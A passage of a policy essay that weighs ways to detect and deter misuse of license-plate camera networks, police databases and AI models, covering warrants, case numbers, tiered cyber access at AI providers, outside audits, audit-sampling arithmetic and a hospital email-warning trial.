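The other main objection is that the provider often doesn't see everything. Amazon, for instance, has told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models from several makers, that the makers have no access to the customers' prompts. The risk scores in the 832-account study are based on activity in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API, so they probably reveal little about misuse through other companies' clouds. OpenAI also wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people behind malicious activity may use different AI models at different stages. Each company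 then sees only the stage that ran on its own model.

The usual answer is that the cloud platform can do the monitoring. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, built its own abuse detection for that service, though it let approved customers opt out of human review. A platform can also notice warning signs without reading prompts. SecurityBrief describes an attacker who broke into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested a higher GPU quota. A cloud company could check a sudden request like that with the account's owner. But relying on platforms again divides the monitoring among several companies, each with its own rules and its own part of the traffic, and so loses some of the advantages of a single monitor.

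No one can stop misuse by monitoring a service that the misuser no longer needs. According to The Next Web, a single subscriber, whom Anthropic believed to be a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on AI models installed on local machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

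## The case for limits before use and checks by outsiders

Other proposals would limit in advance what people can do with a system and have outsiders check the records afterwards. Supporters don't want to rely on operators or providers to watch for misuse, because both gain from more use.

An AI company that charges by the amount of text its model handles earns more when its customers send more. A police department that searches more widely may solve more crimes. A chief who uncovers misuse has to discipline officers and explain the misuse to the press. Each agency that shares its cameras makes Flock's network more valuable to the others. The ACLU (2026) responded to Flock's August changes by arguing that nearly $1 billion of venture capital had locked the company into trading privacy for profit.

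Providers can lose customers over misuse. Some communities have dropped their license-plate cameras because of worries about surveillance, so Flock has good reason to prevent scandals. It has less reason to look hard for misuse that nobody has noticed, since every case it finds may become another scandal.

### A judge's approval for each search

The strictest limit would be to require a warrant before a search. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, published by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, attributes the abuse to letting every officer search people's movements without a warrant. Michael Soyfer, an attorney at the firm, represents residents of San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, who are suing over their cities' cameras.

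In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company. A dense network of license plate cameras can produce much the same history, with gaps wherever there is no camera.

Under a warrant rule, an officer would write a sworn statement explaining why searching for a particular car was likely to turn up evidence of a crime, and a judge would approve or refuse the search. The rule changes the second of the four steps, authorisation. An agency now authorises an officer once, by issuing a login, but under the rule a court would have to authorise each search. The Institute for Justice lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who faces 100 felony counts and is accused of running over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. A judge would be very unlikely to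 approve such searches.

Warrants would also take a lot of work. Houston's police ran 961,395 searches that included Dunwoody's cameras. If a judge spent five minutes on each, they would take about 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. The true figure would be lower, partly because one warrant could cover repeated searches for the same car. Officers would also drop many searches that weren't worth the paperwork, which supporters of warrants would count as a benefit.

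Delay is a more serious objection than cost. A kidnapper's car can cross a state line while an officer is still writing the application. American courts already let police act without a warrant when an emergency leaves no time to get one, and a rule for plate searches could include the same exception. Officers could misuse the exception too, but a judge could review emergency searches the next day, and that list would be much shorter than the full log. Automatic alerts for stolen cars could continue unchanged, since they don't require anyone to search past sightings.

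### A case number for each search

Requiring a case number adds much less work. The officer takes a few seconds to type in the number of the investigation, and the search goes ahead without anyone's approval. The main effect is that someone who reviews the log later can open the case file and see whether the car belongs in it.

The ACLU doubts that Flock's new mandatory case codes will achieve much. Flock first offered the codes as an option in July 2025. Officers have easily evaded its earlier requirements to give a reason. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation before anyone relies on the new rule.

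The doubt is reasonable if the software accepts any number. A stronger version would check each number against the department's case records and reject invented ones. An officer could still enter the number of a real but unrelated case, and only a reviewer who opened the file would notice.

Case numbers may also lead Flock to keep data longer. Its new Evidence Mode preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number, instead of letting it expire after seven days. The ACLU would welcome this if Flock kept only the sightings that police had identified as evidence. But if the feature preserved everything an officer searched, Flock could end up keeping its whole national database indefinitely, especially if every search required a case number.

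### Checking who the customer is

Identity verification changes the first step and is done once per customer instead of once per use. Ansari traces the idea in AI to Egan and Heim, who argued in 2023 that the US government should make companies that rent out computing power verify the identities of customers developing advanced AI. Heim and other colleagues later proposed that these companies also secure the computing power, keep records and enforce the rules.

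People who distrust providers have a reason to prefer a legal duty to a voluntary one, because a company can't relax a legal duty to win customers from a stricter competitor. But the company would still do the checking, and would have to collect a lot of personal information. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that critics consider identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules.

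Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, see more promise in combining identity with other signals. If a classifier flagged a customer's requests as possibly dangerous and the customer's use of computing power jumped at the same time, the cloud company could inspect selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. A company that tests software for security flaws would then set off fewer false alarms. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether monitoring by cloud companies is practical.

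Checking a customer's identity also does little to stop a well-resourced organisation that can supply genuine documents. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The underlying technology for fifteen was already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

### How tiered access works

Tiered access combines identity checks with limits on what each customer can do. The provider offers the public a model that refuses most dangerous work, and relaxes the refusals for customers who prove they need help with such work. AI companies have developed this approach furthest for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often make the same requests.

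Anthropic first gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened its cyber tools more widely, to users who passed identity checks.

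The two companies' programmes now look more alike. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work, so professionals need a way around this. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. The table gives the rules for both programmes as of early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

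| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default cap on users; target of two days for a decision |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
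| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, reviewing code, testing fixes | Organisations and individuals | Doesn't by itself relax refusals on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research, with specialised cyber models | Organisations | The newest cyber model needs a separate approval |

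To get Red Team Access, a small firm that clients pay to break into their systems and find weak points must have an administrator send Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number. An industry accreditation in the firm's name would count as proof of its work. Without one, the firm must have been in business for a year and employ at least two certified testers. It must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference with confidential parts blacked out. The firm must confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and meets several other security requirements.

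Anthropic approves the firm, and the firm's administrator then adds individual testers, much as a police department decides who gets Flock logins. But the administrator can add only people on the team named in the application, and Anthropic caps their number at 75. If the firm exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

The rules on passing access along limit sprawl even more. A firm's approval covers work on its own systems. To use the model for clients, the firm needs separate approval for each service, and its staff must review the results before a client receives them. Clients can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let customers do so. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for others, and sends firms that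 want to serve clients to a separate partner programme.

Both companies keep checking customers after admitting them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their requests so it can look for misuse. Most customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of flagged requests. At OpenAI, the relaxed settings stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects.

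Tiered access therefore affects all four steps, but mainly the first two. The provider may spend days or weeks vetting each customer, but then has almost no extra work for each request. This suits a system that handles millions of requests from a few thousand customers much better than a warrant would.

Access tiers can differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers could use, completed 95.0 per cent. On these requests, a criminal who got Blue access by deception would have gained almost nothing over ordinary access, while one who got Red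 access would have met few refusals.

### Who gets through the vetting

Critics object that vetting favours large, established organisations. The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large organisations, and when Anthropic added more in June, it again chose those whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

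It made sense to start with them because a fix to a widely used operating system also protects a small clinic that has never heard of Glasswing. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

The argument is less convincing for security firms, which compete for clients. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that access to models had become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. A skilled tester who works alone can't apply for the Red tier at either company, and a new firm may lack the certificates and past contracts that an older rival has. Those who don't qualify still face the refusals that many defenders were encountering across the leading models in August, according to Axios'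 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Both companies have tried to widen access. Independent researchers can use Anthropic's lowest tier if they show a government-issued identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A subsidy helps a water company that can't afford the tools, but not a lone tester whom the rules exclude.

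People who distrust providers also object that the provider still makes the decisions about access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Only the Specialized tier has an outside reviewer, the US government, and that tier serves the fewest customers. But OpenAI states that buying its products doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, so both companies are at least prepared to turn down some paid use.

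### Letting outsiders check the records

Independent audits keep the first three steps the same but change who carries out the review. The ACLU wants one for Flock's Audit Assistance tool. Flock says that departments identified more misuse after it introduced the tool. The ACLU replies that the tool could be catching 95 per cent or 5 per cent of the officers who misuse the system.

An outside evaluator could narrow that range by planting test cases. Officers who agreed to help could imitate 100 stalkers, for example by searching for the same car every evening, and the evaluator would count how many the tool flagged. The provider would need to arrange this only occasionally, and individual agencies would have little extra work.

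Auditors could also pick searches at random and compare them with the case files. If they check a share *s* of all searches, and an officer has made *n* improper ones, the chance that they pick at least one of his is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

A sheriff's deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Auditing one in every thousand searches would have had a 26 per cent chance of picking at least one of his, and auditing one in every hundred would have had a 95 per cent chance. But a police officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times, so the larger audit would have had a 25 per cent chance of picking at least one of those searches.

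Checking one in a hundred of the Houston searches would mean opening about 9,600 case files. At ten minutes each, that is 1,600 hours, or most of a year's work for one auditor. Reviewing warrants would take judges many times longer, but an audit finds misuse only after it has happened.

Publishing the logs would let far more people review them. The website Have I Been Flocked collects search logs that some local governments have made public, and lets drivers look up their own plates. In Milwaukee, a police officer's romantic partner and the partner's ex used it and found that the officer had been tracking them. He had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. The department later took Flock access away from most of its officers.

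Drivers know things that an auditor doesn't, such as whether they have recently reported a crime or broken up with a police officer. Most of the cases that the Institute for Justice collected came to light because victims complained, often as part of a wider stalking allegation, and only a few began with an internal investigation. A public log lets victims find out about the stalking even if the stalker never contacts them. Reporters can use the log too. The Pinellas County case and one in Georgetown, Indiana, both began when journalists noticed odd patterns in the departments' audit data.

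An agency has to do some work each time it publishes a log, but no extra work for each search. But criminals could look up their plates as easily as anyone else. A burglar who found that detectives had searched for his car ten times in a week might leave town or change cars. Agencies could publish the entries after six months, or when a case closed, but by then a stalking victim might already have been harmed. The Milwaukee searches went on for only two months. As a compromise, agencies could give an independent auditor the full log immediately and release a copy to the public later.

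An AI model's logs are unsuitable for publication because the requests may contain a patient's history or a company's unreleased code. Outside review would have to rely on auditors bound to secrecy.

### Smaller pools and earlier deletion

The remaining measures reduce how much a single login can reach. An agency's cameras could start out closed to every other agency, and its administrator would authorise each partner once, individually. At ten minutes per decision, approving 50 neighbouring departments would take about a working day. Approving all 5,999 possible partners would take about 1,000 hours, so hardly anyone would do it. If all 6,000 agencies stopped at 50 partners, the network would have 300,000 links, compared with about 12 million if they all shared as widely as Atlanta.

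Limits of this kind are easier to enforce than limits based on purpose. Flock's software can identify which agency a login belongs to, but it can't verify an officer's stated purpose. The ACLU doubts Flock's new filter by type of offence for much the same reason.

Smaller pools would slow some honest police work. A detective following a stolen car across three states would have to ask each department along the route for help, or ask for temporary access. A separate pool for stolen cars and missing people could cover the most urgent of these cases, but it would need its own check that officers used it only for that purpose.

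Early deletion leaves less to find, without changing any of the four steps or adding work to a search. The ACLU recommends keeping plate sightings for 48 hours, while Flock's new default is seven days. At 20 billion scans a month, a network that kept everything for 30 days would hold about 20 billion sightings, compared with about 4.7 billion if it kept them for seven days and 1.3 billion if it kept them for 48 hours.

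Flock's figures on how much police would lose from shorter retention are hard to reconcile. When it shortened the default, the company said that roughly 90 per cent of searches already happened within a week of the data's collection. Yet Langley had told The Drive that cutting retention from 30 days to 14 would mean 30 per cent fewer crimes solved. Both can be true only if the few searches that reach back more than two weeks are about four times as likely to solve a crime as the rest. That is possible, since detectives may look further back in serious cases, but Flock would need to publish the evidence.

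Deletion protects people best against someone who later becomes curious about where they have been. It does much less against an officer who searches for the same car every day, because he can write down each sighting before the system deletes it. AI models have no close equivalent. The nearest would be deleting customers' stored requests, which an investigator would need as evidence.

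## Do operators read their logs, and does it stop misuse?

Someone has to read the log, no matter who is responsible for monitoring. A supervisor can't discipline an officer for searches nobody has looked at, and an alert from the provider's software has no effect until an administrator opens it. Police databases logged officers' searches long before Flock existed, so there is older evidence of how often departments read those logs.

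### Police databases before Flock

For *Across US, police officers misuse confidential databases* (2016), the Associated Press asked all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments how they had punished database misuse. The requests covered driver and criminal-history records, including the FBI's NCIC. Misuse by officers and other employees led to more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations between 2013 and 2015. More than 250 further cases ended in reprimands, counselling or other light penalties, and agencies didn't specify the punishment in over 90 others.

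These are counts of punishments, and the Associated Press thought they greatly understated misuse. Some departments refused to answer, and others said they didn't track misuse at all. A department that never reads its log has no cases to report, so it looks the same as a department with no misuse. The total may also include a few cases that don't belong, because the files didn't always show whether database misuse was the only reason for the penalty.

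The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013) covers a year in which more than 11,000 police users ran about 3.8 million queries on driver's licence records through a state website. The state's investigations had found misuse by 88 of these users, or 0.8 per cent. The auditors then searched the log for users who looked up people with their own name or surname, or who looked up one sex much more than the other. Over half of the users fitted at least one of these patterns.

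Honest police work can produce the search patterns the auditors questioned, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of Minnesota's police were snooping. An officer called Johnson will meet many other Johnsons in Minnesota, and if police stop more men than women, an honest patrol officer will look up more men too. The auditors didn't follow up the questionable searches. Their evaluation manager told lawmakers that the exercise was only meant to show whether the problem went beyond a few people, according to MPR News' *Auditor: State not adequately monitoring use of driver's license database* (2013).

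But the figure of 88 is no better an estimate of the total, because it includes only people someone had investigated. The two state offices that kept the logs did little monitoring. A month before the report came out, the state's natural resources department revealed that one of its enforcement staff had opened licence records thousands of times while off duty. MPR News reported that about 90 per cent of his searches were for women, the kind of pattern the auditors could find with a simple count.

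The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor thought police chiefs were best placed to do the checking, since they know their employees' schedules and duties. In an update the following year, in April 2014, the office reported that the state had begun random audits and introduced a tool that searched the log for unusual patterns. Flock released a similar tool twelve years later.

*Operation Impala* (2020), an inquiry by the Crime and Corruption Commission in Queensland, Australia, examined seven public bodies, including the state police. The police database recorded every access, but the police hardly ever audited the records unless someone complained. An earlier watchdog had told them in November 2000 to start regular audits, both random and targeted, and almost 20 years later they still hadn't. The police commissioner agreed at the hearings that misuse was prevalent and put it at one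 in 75 staff.

A senior Queensland officer testified that there were so many queries that manually auditing even a few per cent of them would be "almost impossible". When pressed, he accepted that his force could check a sample from a small group of records, such as those of vulnerable people. Queensland's police could therefore have done some of the auditing they neglected, even with the system they had.

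Software doesn't help much if nobody deals with its alerts. The Gold Coast hospital service, also in Queensland, had a program that flagged staff who opened the records of patients with names like their own. In the three financial years to 2019, the service recorded 2,730 suspected privacy breaches. It had confirmed 48 and still had to assess or investigate the other 2,682. A smaller service at Mackay had a backlog of about 1,000 reports. Its head of staffing estimated that one extra employee could clear them in a year, which works out to roughly four per working day.

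*Shining a light on betrayal*, a September 2019 report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, found that 31 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales couldn't fully monitor their own computer systems. Some forces with monitoring software used its data only when they already had reasonable suspicion of someone, so they didn't use it to identify new suspects.

### The Braselton case

An unread log can contain searches like those of Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. He and Marci Bakely broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes. According to The Inquirer, she put up cameras at home, swept her walls for hidden ones and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. When she pressed him in July 2024, he told her he had used a "Flock camera," called it a lapse in judgment and promised never to look again.

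The log records about 600 searches for the plates of Bakely and her teenage daughter over about 13 months, or roughly three every two days. He ran many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The searches stopped in August 2025, so most must have come after his promise.

Bakely found out how many there were when she heard about the Have I Been Flocked website on the local news and typed in her plate. In August 2025 she asked a court for a restraining order and wrote that Steffman was using the cameras to track her. The judge called his conduct "concerning" but refused the order, saying she had no evidence to support her current allegations. He suggested she complain to the local sheriff, whose office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI).

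State agents arrested Steffman that November on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of license-plate readers. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation said he had used the system to harass and stalk "multiple individuals." He died in April 2026, in what officials described as a suicide, so the charges never went to trial.

Simple software could have found these searches. A monthly list of each user's most-searched plates would very probably have shown Bakely's near the top, and the times of the searches would have been a second warning. But Steffman ran the department that should have made the list. Bakely lived about 15 miles from Steffman's office, so Steffman's searches probably covered other agencies' cameras too, and those agencies would have received copies of the log entries. The published account doesn't mention any of them raising the alarm. His entries would have been a few lines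 among the thousands they receive from other agencies.

In an April 2026 talk, Langley cited a case much like this one as evidence that Flock's safeguards work, because investigators had used the audit logs. But the investigation started only because a victim kept asking for help after a judge turned her down.

### Why typed reasons failed

The reason an officer gives for each search should make the log easier to review. Flock tells officers in its training guides to be specific, but many entered whatever text would bring up the results.

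The best figures come from Norfolk, Virginia, where the Institute for Justice (IJ) obtained records of automated license plate reader (ALPR) searches through its lawsuit against the city. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that officers ran 230,000 searches in two years, and that three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

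Norfolk's total comes to about 315 searches a day. To get a fuller explanation for those three entries alone, a supervisor would have had to question officers about roughly 100 searches a day.

The pattern was similar in Joplin, Missouri. The local advocacy group DeFlock Joplin requested the police department's audit logs and found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs." Fewer than 3 per cent were linked to a criminal case, The Inquirer reported. The group opposes the cameras, but there is little room for bias in counting the words in a public record.

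A one-word reason doesn't prove misuse, since an officer looking for a stolen car may well type only "stolen." But if most honest searches carry a vague label, a dishonest one with the same label doesn't stand out. A reviewer could only use the entry to spot misuse if misusers were more likely than other officers to write something odd, and they have every reason to write something ordinary. Someone who types "la la la la" is probably careless, and could be less dangerous than a stalker who types "inv."

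Departments could have refused vague entries or questioned the officers who made them. Some didn't enforce their own rules. The Alexandria Times in Virginia obtained records showing at least 56 apparent cases of misuse of that city's Flock data. In most cases, the officer had broken department policy by leaving out a case number or an adequate explanation.

Flock now makes officers choose a standard offence type from a menu. This prevents nonsense entries and makes the log easier to sort, but an officer can still choose "stolen vehicle" when it isn't true. Logged reasons are more useful when someone compares them. If an officer has searched for one plate under five unrelated case numbers, at least some of those numbers need explaining, even though each entry looks fine by itself.

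### What changed in April 2026

Audit Assistance, which Flock released in April 2026, automates such comparisons. Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement, describes earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive." The tool monitors searches continuously. It was free and, at first, optional for agencies.

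Flock has disclosed some of what the tool flags, including repeated searches for the same vehicle and searches by off-duty officers, according to The Inquirer. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, adds searches for one plate under several case numbers. All of these can be innocent. A detective may check for a murder suspect's car every morning, or search from home after a late call from a witness.

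The tool may also work worst where misuse is common, because it compares searches with the agency's usual searches. In a department where many officers look up their relatives, another such search might not stand out.

Within months of the release, dozens of Georgia officers had resigned, lost their jobs, gone on leave or faced criminal charges. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that agencies mostly began finding the misuse after the tool came out. The police department in Albany, in south-west Georgia, audited its Flock searches and asked the GBI to investigate. In July 2026 the bureau arrested five officers, all of whom the department fired. They each faced between one and 11 counts of misusing plate data, and were also charged with violating their oath of office. Flock said its tool had flagged the signs of misconduct, while the GBI credited an "internal audit" in a statement quoted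 by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

In Hall County, Georgia, the sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and judged 85, about 11 per cent, to be "anomalous or suspicious in nature." At least seven deputies resigned or were fired. The office may have picked the 758 because they looked odd, so the 11 per cent is not a reliable estimate for other departments, or even for the rest of Hall County's searches.

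The sheriff's office in neighbouring Habersham County fired a deputy in July for running searches on someone he was in a relationship with, and officials called it "an isolated incident." In August, an internal audit found that a second deputy had done much the same thing.

The count in the Institute for Justice's database also rose quickly, from 197 incidents in a September 2026 copy to 279 in the latest one, from later that autumn. Besides cases of officers misusing the system, the database includes wrongful stops after a camera misread a plate, and cameras whose owner nobody could identify. Several officers in one scandal appear as separate entries, and the institute may add older cases when it learns of them. The total is therefore a better guide to how many incidents have come to light than to how many happened in a given month.

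### The tool or the newspapers?

The tool arrived during a public controversy, and either the tool or the controversy could have caused the rise in cases. The arrest of the Braselton chief had already made news in Georgia, residents were fighting their cities' contracts with Flock, and campaigners were publishing search logs online. A police chief who read about nearby arrests had good reason to check his own officers' searches even without the new tool.

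The timing offers some support for Audit Assistance, since the Albany arrests came in July, before the Washington Post published its national investigation in August. The sheriff of Bibb County, where three former deputies face stalking charges, said the tool had uncovered the misuse, Techlicious reported. Savannah's mayor said the software identified possible misuse there and an internal investigation followed.

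Reporters also found cases. At least six entries in the Institute for Justice database from August and September 2026 describe departments that acted after a journalist asked questions, requested records or noticed strange patterns in the logs. In one, a deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, had searched for his former fiancée's license plate thousands of times over several years. His department fired him only after a reporter inquired.

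Georgia's numbers also reflect its laws. The state makes misuse of license-plate readers a crime, and its bureau of investigation takes on such cases. An officer there may be publicly arrested for misuse that leads to a quiet reprimand elsewhere.

Separating the tool's effect from that of press coverage would require comparing agencies that had turned the tool on with agencies that hadn't, over the same months. This was still possible in mid-August, when only about a third of Flock's agency customers were using it, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. If the press had caused the whole rise, the two groups should have found misuse at similar rates. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because chiefs who volunteer for an audit tool are probably more willing to look for misuse. Once Flock has made the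 tool compulsory, there will be no agencies without it to use for comparison.

On the available evidence, the tool probably started many of the Georgia cases, and the publicity then led more departments to use it or search by hand. Nobody has good enough data to say more exactly how much the tool and the publicity each contributed.

Many of the entries that a new audit tool turned up had been in the logs for a long time. A former officer in Polk County, Georgia, now faces charges over searches she ran in 2024 and 2025, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. If supervisors had been reading their logs all along, the tool would have turned up very little. Hall County's sheriff blamed Flock, saying the company had failed "from the beginning" by not providing audit tools. Flock replied that it had offered detailed logs since "Day 1." Both statements can be true, because Flock could have offered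 detailed logs without tools for auditing them, which would explain how a complete log can go unread for years.

The wave of cases doesn't prove that misuse has fallen since April. A dispatch supervisor in Conyers, Georgia, allegedly made more than 30 improper searches between April and July, as agencies were starting to use the tool. New cases were still appearing in late November, when DeFlock The USA's *Officer Fired for Misusing Flock Cameras* (2026) reported that a police sergeant in North Little Rock, Arkansas, had been fired.

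### A warning on the same night

A hospital trial gives better evidence on whether reacting to a log changes behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018 for opening the records of patients they weren't treating.

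The researchers write that 219 of these employees, chosen at random, got an email on the night of the incident. The email said they had been identified as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 got no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so that the email would be the only difference between the two groups.

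| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Only 2 per cent of the people who were sent a warning were caught doing it again, compared with 40 per cent of the control group, a 95 per cent lower rate. That is a very large difference for one automatic email, but a hospital shouldn't credit the email with everyone who stopped, because 60 per cent of the control group weren't caught again either.

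The system recorded what everyone in the trial opened, but that hadn't stopped any of the 444 employees from misusing it the first time. Two in five of those who got no warning did it again, nearly always with the same patient's record. The warned employees had learned that a person or program was checking the log. The email also needed no reviewer, unlike the alerts that piled up on the Gold Coast.

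The result warrants caution. The trial took place in one hospital, and one of its three authors, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Decentrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists Protenus as the lead sponsor. The published paper describes the trial as "nonrandomized" but says in its methods that the warned employees were randomly selected. If the hospital chose them in some other way, the groups might have differed from the start, though probably not by enough to explain a gap this wide. The paper also seems carelessly edited, since its statistical methods include an unrelated line about hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs.

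Jiang and colleagues could also count only repeat violations that the software caught. An employee who had received the email might have asked a colleague to open the record, or used a terminal where someone else was logged in.

Police departments would find the method harder to copy. A hospital knows which staff are treating which patient, and the researchers report that every flagged access later proved to be a real violation. Police have no list of which officers are entitled to search for each passing car, so their system would send some warnings to honest detectives. But those detectives could read an email such as "you have searched for this plate 12 times" in a few seconds, and it would contain no accusation.

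The offenders may also differ. Much hospital snooping is probably curiosity about a colleague or relative, and a curious person loses little by stopping. Someone obsessed with a former partner may carry on after a warning, or find another way to follow her. In such cases, departments would need to open an investigation, not just send an email.

### Deterrence, detection and proof

Logs that nobody reads seem to deter misuse poorly. Steffman carried on for a year after admitting to his victim that he had used Flock. The Idaho sheriff kept searching for his wife's car in the weeks after a prosecutor filed a complaint about him with the state's attorney general. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job over 192 improper searches told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department misused the system and that the department didn't audit enough. His chief replied that an audit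 had found only one offender. The officer had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but even if he was wrong about his colleagues, his belief that nobody was checking is relevant to whether logs deter misuse.

Logging did not deter any of these people. Officers who decided against looking up a neighbour because they remembered the log don't appear in anyone's figures, so logging may prevent more casual misuse than the cases suggest. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission was confident that knowing audits take place is enough to make staff behave better. Miami-Dade's police have acted on the same idea with quarterly audits, in which any officer may have to explain a search. Neither example includes a before-and-after count of misuse. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at a Taiwanese hospital, asked staff about monitoring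 and punishment, but it measured whether they said they intended to follow the rules, not whether they followed them. The hospital email trial remains the best evidence, and it supports a quick response to misuse more than logging itself.

Logs are more useful for detection, if a person or program reviews them. Repeated searches for one plate are easy to count, and most known stalking cases involve dozens or hundreds of searches. A single search for a former partner's car may be enough to find her new address, and it is much harder to distinguish from police work.

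The 40-odd cases of Flock misuse found so far may not be the total, though the company's supporters treat them as nearly the whole problem. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, told the Post that they were "an infinitesimally small number" beside hundreds of thousands of officers. In a single year, Minnesota caught 0.8 per cent of the users of its licence records misusing them. The same share of Flock's 140,000 active users would be about 1,100 people, although the two systems differ too much for that to be an estimate of Flock's hidden misuse.

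Logs have the best record as proof of misuse. A former sheriff's deputy in California who had used Flock in a campaign against his former fiancée got six years in prison after a jury convicted him of stalking, unauthorised access to data and other offences. The police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking. Proving misuse is also easier than detecting it, because the investigator already knows whose searches to look for. H.C. van Pelt makes a similar point in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* on Have I Been Flocked, warning that misconduct is much harder to identify and confirm while it is still going on.

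A log can prove misuse only to people who can see it. A Wisconsin woman seeking a restraining order against a police officer could state in her petition that he had searched for her license plate and her partner's 179 times. Bakely told a judge that a police chief was tracking her through Flock. She was right, but she couldn't get the records that would have shown it was still happening.

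## Can automated detection find rare misuse among millions of uses?

Few departments could read every entry in their logs. They can check a random sample or use software to flag odd-looking searches. A random sample usually misses people who misuse the system only a few times. Software can examine every search, but when misusers are rare, most of the people it flags may be innocent.

### Checking searches at random

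An auditor who happens to pick an improper search still has to recognise it as improper. If auditors check a share *r* of all searches and recognise an improper one with probability *q*, the chance of catching someone who has made *k* of them is

1 − (1 − *rq*)ᵏ.

Suppose auditors check one search in a hundred and recognise every improper one they see. They would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching someone who made five improper searches, and an over 99 per cent chance of catching someone who made 600, as the police chief in Braselton did.

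Now suppose the auditors see only the typed reasons, which are so vague that the auditors recognise just one in twenty of the improper searches they check. Their chance of catching the person with 600 searches falls to about 26 per cent. To make up for this, they would have to check one search in five instead of one in a hundred. Opening the case file is therefore a better use of their time, unless it takes more than twenty times as long as reading the log entry.

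Auditors who recognise more improper searches also catch people sooner. The Braselton chief ran about 46 of these searches a month. Auditors who recognised every improper search would, on average, have found one of his after a little over two months. If they had recognised only one in twenty, they would have needed more than three years.

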